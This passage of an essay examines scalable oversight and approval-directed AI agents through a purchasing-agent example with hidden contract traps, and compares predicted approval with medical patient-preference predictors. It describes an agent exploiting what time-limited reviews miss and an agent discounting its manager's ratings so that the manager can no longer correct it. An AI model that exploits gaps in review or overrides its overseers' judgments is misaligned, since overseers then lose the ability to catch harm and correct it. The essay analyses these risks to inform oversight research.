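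Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, thinks people focus too much on actions that nobody could ever judge. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, he argues that the more central case is an AI system taking many actions, any one of which people would understand given enough time, but they don't have that much time for each. He accepts that some actions could be too subtle to judge even with a project's entire budget, and that it then doesn't matter whether people could judge them with unlimited time. But he expects much of the risk to come from early powerful systems that aren't far beyond human ability. He finds it implausible that people would miss a dangerous action by such a system if they spent the whole budget investigating it.

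A discussion below the essay describes an AI system that changes a company's software. A reviewer must decide how good the change is and whether it adds a security hole, but doesn't need to know the best way to write it. With enough time, the reviewer can read the relevant code, the tests and the record of what the system did. Shlegeris suggests that if larger models need fewer examples to learn, it may be best to train them on far fewer and far more expensive ratings than companies use now.

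If Shlegeris is right, random checks look much more useful, because they replace many quick but inadequate reviews with a few good ones. His view seems more plausible for software and contracts written by current systems than for the plans of a system far more capable than its reviewers. But Christiano's condition applies to long reviews too, because an agent that knows what a 40-hour review would miss can exploit that, just as it could exploit what a glance would miss.

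A company could try to find out which situation it is in by giving some randomly chosen orders 1 hour of review, others 10 and others 100. If the rate at which reviewers find harm keeps rising with the hours, judging is possible but takes a lot of time, and shorter reviews have been missing harm. If the rate levels off, the reviewers may have found nearly everything, or they may be unable to recognize the harm that remains, and the company can't tell which from the reviews alone.

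## Is predicted approval still the principal's approval?

Suppose the purchasing agent has to choose between three contracts for pumps. Contract A is the cheapest, and it contains the price-tripling clause that the manager would find in five hours of study. Contract B costs slightly more and contains the hidden pricing formula that nobody at the company could work out in a month. Contract C is the dearest and has no traps. The manager's ratings depend on how much the manager knows:

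| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual approval: what the manager would say now | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Deliberated approval: after five hours of study | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Fully informed approval: if the manager understood everything | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

An agent that predicts actual approval signs A, one that predicts deliberated approval signs B, and one that predicts fully informed approval signs C. Each acts on the manager's approval in some sense.

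The company would be happiest with C, but no check can supply fully informed approval. It can compare the prediction with the manager's rating after a glance at a sampled contract or after five hours on it, but neither rating comes from a manager who understands everything. A predictor of informed approval therefore depends on a theory of what the manager would think after learning things they may never learn.

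### How long should the principal think?

More thought seems the natural way to get from deliberated approval to informed approval, but a very long period of it might change the principal's priorities as well as his information. Christiano raised this worry in his Arbital essay on Hugh and Arthur. Hugh might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. Merely finding himself inside a thought experiment could do this.

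Christiano preferred to ask what Hugh would say after "a few hours", ideally spent at his desk under completely normal conditions. Hugh's values and beliefs shouldn't change much in a setting so close to ordinary life. His answer is also easier to predict, because a short period leaves less room for unexpected lines of thought.

But a few hours won't expose the formula in contract B. Christiano hoped to improve on Hugh's present judgment gradually, by starting with simple agents and simple overseers and making both more capable in parallel. He thought the simple overseers would only need to approve of the change and recognise which changes are improvements. The second condition is demanding, because a manager considering an AI adviser to read contracts has to tell a good adviser from one that is only persuasive, and that may be as hard as reading the contracts.

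### Does the proposal turn into value learning?

*Value learning* means building a model of what the principal cares about and acting on it. Part of the appeal of predicted approval is that nobody has to get such a model exactly right, but the agent may end up relying on one anyway. Suppose a supplier offers to take over all the factory's maintenance for twenty years in return for a share of its profits. The argument then goes as follows:

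1. Some actions open to a capable agent, such as this deal, resemble nothing the principal has rated.
2. For such an action, the predictor can't get an answer from similar past cases. It needs a general account of why the principal approves of things.
3. An account that covers new cases has to represent what the principal cares about, such as cost, safety and the company's independence.
4. The agent takes whichever action scores highest on that account.
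5. Real ratings of unfamiliar actions are too rare to show which of several plausible accounts is right.

The agent therefore behaves like a value learner on unfamiliar actions, and it errs in the same way if its model of the manager's values is wrong. To illustrate the fifth premise, suppose 200 of the year's 1,000,000 orders are unfamiliar. Sampling 1 in 1,000 orders then has an 82% chance of missing all 200.

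The third premise leaves out that predicting a rating also requires the agent to represent what the manager would notice and believe. A good predictor of deliberated approval signs contract B, which a good value learner refuses. So the two designs do differ, but in this case the difference counts against predicted approval.

*Act based agents*, Christiano's essay that groups approval-directed agents with narrow value learners, shows how narrow preferences gradually become broad ones, and doesn't claim a sharp boundary between them. For example, a chess player may want to castle, keep a bishop, win the game, earn respect for a research team, and live a fulfilling life. Christiano didn't know at which of these levels learning is feasible, or at which an agent can safely make mistakes.

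### What real answers still control

Defenders can reply that a real answer overrides the model. If the coin selects the maintenance deal and the manager rates it 0.10, the predictor has to change, even if its account of the manager's values strongly supported the deal. In Christiano's description of the version that learns from examples, Arthur estimates what Hugh will say "if Hugh says anything at all", so Hugh's actual answer determines whether the estimate was right.

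For contract B, the override works against the company, because the real rating of 0.85 pulls the predictor towards signing. The company could make informed approval the target instead. But then the 0.85 is only evidence about the target, and an agent that is confident in its model can attribute the rating to the manager's ignorance. It would be right about contract B but could be disastrously wrong about the maintenance deal, and the manager could no longer correct it simply by answering. The central difficulty, it seems to me, is that an agent that treats the manager's rating as final repeats the manager's mistakes, while any other agent needs some other way to know when the manager is mistaken.

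Another reply is that the principal can change their mind. An agent with a fixed goal may keep a mistaken one forever, but Arthur can change his reasoning, his way of making decisions and even his overseer if Hugh approves. Hugh doesn't have to settle a question until it arises. Christiano considered it an advantage that the overseer changes while the overseer's values stay the same.

This works well if the manager learns something. When the formula in contract B doubles the company's costs, the manager can rate such contracts badly from then on, and can re-rate old ones so that the predictor doesn't have to wait for the coin. New ratings can't undo a contract the company has already signed, and if the manager never discovers the harm, they have no reason to reconsider.

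The agent also chooses acts one at a time, without trying to secure any long-run outcome. If its model of the manager's values is wrong, it may place one bad order after another, but it has no plan that depends on keeping the model wrong. Issa Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects several doubts about whether this difference is real, including the complaint that maximizing approval still means taking whichever action has the highest score. I think choosing acts separately limits the damage from a wrong model, but a single act, such as signing the maintenance deal, can have consequences that last for decades.

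In *Act based agents*, Christiano expected that the agent would not take an action if people couldn't understand how it served their goals. This assumes that people give low ratings to what they don't understand, but he admitted in an earlier essay that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them. If Hugh's approval also governs Arthur's internal steps, as Christiano proposed, Arthur won't search for actions that Hugh misjudges, because Hugh would disapprove of the search. That would help against an agent that deliberately looks for misleading contracts, but not if the predictor had simply learned that contracts like B get good ratings, since the manager might not object to any step.

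### When the imagined judge drifts

A reader of Byrnes's 2026 post, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, objected that nothing corrects imagined approval if it drifts away from what is good. Sampled checks supply only part of the missing correction. For any action,

prediction − merit = (prediction − rating) + (rating − merit)

where merit is the rating the action deserves. A check measures the first difference on the right, and training reduces it. For contract B, the prediction and the deliberated rating are both 0.85, so the first difference is zero and the second is the whole error of 0.65. Checks can stop the imagined manager from drifting away from the real one, but they can't detect that both are wrong.

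Another participant thought that at least long-term strategy is testable, because people either achieve their goals or don't. Results do provide feedback that doesn't depend on the judge's opinions, if somebody can recognise them in time.

In some of Byrnes's examples, there is no real judge to consult. People may take pride in living up to Jesus or to a cartoon character, but neither can correct them if they are wrong about what he would approve of. Predicting the wishes of someone who can't answer is a routine problem in medicine.

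### Relatives who predict a patient's wishes

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a married 26-year-old woman who suffers a severe brain injury after her heart stops. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

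In many countries, a patient's relatives are supposed to use *substituted judgment*, which means deciding as the patient would have. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates this into a question about what the patient would have chosen and a moral claim that one ought to follow the answer. Someone could accept either part and reject the other.

In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies of how well people answer the first question. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and their representatives tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the predictions were right 68% of the time. Representatives the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and earlier conversations about the patient's wishes didn't improve accuracy. According to *I Wish I Knew* (2025), such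 conversations seem only to make representatives less likely to say they don't know.

People may make these errors partly because they fill gaps in their knowledge with their own preferences. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partners' decisions. The participants expected their partners to decide much as they would themselves. A language model with little information about the purchasing manager could similarly predict what most managers would say.

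High accuracy doesn't prove that the predictor knows the person either. In a later study of hypothetical strokes, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, representatives correctly predicted 96% of patients' choices about a clot-dissolving drug. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so somebody who always guessed "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. The usual correction for chance agreement is

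κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for chance. Here it gives (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. The purchasing company should be just as suspicious of a predictor that earns its high accuracy on orders that nearly everyone would approve.

### Statistical and personalized predictors

A crude rule can predict patients' wishes about as accurately as their representatives do. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a rule, based on American surveys, that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the representatives in 78.4%. Both figures are higher than the 68%, probably because these scenarios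 were easier. The researchers also had to interpret vague prognoses such as "unlikely" to apply the rule.

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a more refined *patient preference predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, large surveys would record people's characteristics, attitudes, experiences and treatment preferences. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would probably have wanted.

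In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed personalizing the predictor by fine-tuning a language model on the patient's own emails, medical records or answers to questionnaires. The model would also estimate how certain the patient was and how much they wanted their family involved. Such a model might predict that S would want the feeding tube even if most women like her wouldn't.

This version was still untested in 2026, when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. The nearest test is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Starke, Jox and colleagues, who used other machine-learning methods on data from 1,811 Swiss participants. Their three models used basic demographic data, data likely to appear in health records, or richer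 information about the person's preferences. All three were better than the person's partner at predicting whether the person would want resuscitation, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. That is encouraging, but it is only slightly above the 68% in the 2006 review and concerns a single decision.

Earp and colleagues also point to simulations of 1,052 people, which researchers built by giving language models long interviews with each person. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy would be much better than most relatives achieve. It would be, but 85% of a person's own consistency is a different measure. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the simulations would match

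0.85 × 0.80 = 68%

of them, no better than the relatives in the review. The comparison is rough because the surveys asked about other things.

All these tests rely on competent people answering hypothetical questions. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can confirm a prediction with a patient who lacks capacity, and that a patient who recovers may have changed. They consider hypothetical tests the best available substitute.

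The tests may also measure the wrong thing. A predictor could aim at the choice a patient would really make or at the choice that best fits the patient's values, and Earp and colleagues favour the second. They argue that doctors shouldn't withhold intravenous drugs just because a morbid fear of needles would have made the patient refuse. This is sensible, but it moves from predicting approval to learning values. If researchers had asked that patient beforehand, the patient would have said no, and a predictor that recommended the drugs would have been marked wrong.

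### Does a correct prediction respect the person?

Some critics think a predictor could be accurate and still fail to respect the patient. One view is that a substitute decision should use only the reasons and evidence the patient would have used, which rules out statistics about people of the same age and sex, even when they give the right answer. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) describes this as a key limitation of the population-based predictor. A related objection is that a machine can't appreciate the patient's reasons at all.

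Earp and colleagues reply that critics don't hold relatives to this standard. If a wife told her husband last month what she wanted and he reports it correctly, few people would say he failed to respect her because he didn't understand her reasons. This seems to answer the objection about understanding reasons, but it works less well against the philosopher Mainz's objection that patients can have preferences about *how* others decide for them. Someone may not want an algorithm to read their social media posts, or may want their family to decide even if the family is sometimes wrong. Earp and colleagues would address this by making the predictor voluntary and letting people choose which data it uses.

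Patients seem to disagree about whether it matters more which decisions get made or who makes them, a question Shalowitz and colleagues had raised. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still prioritized family involvement after learning that relatives often don't know their preferences.

The purchasing manager can have such preferences too. Suppose the agent correctly predicts that the manager would approve of dropping a supplier the company has used for thirty years. The manager may still want to make that decision personally, and predicted approval doesn't give the agent permission to act. Hospitals have a better reason to rely on prediction, because they can't ask the patient. The company could ask the manager and relies on prediction only to save the manager's time, which is a poor reason when the decision is important.

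A proposal from medicine would also turn some predictions into real approval. Two of Earp and colleagues' commentators suggested using the predictor to draft a patient's advance instructions, which the patient could correct and approve while still competent. The company could similarly show the manager invented cases, such as the maintenance deal, and the decision the agent would make in each. The manager should write down their own answer before seeing the agent's. This would reveal disagreements about unfamiliar deals before the company signs any, but the manager would approve of contract B in this exercise too.
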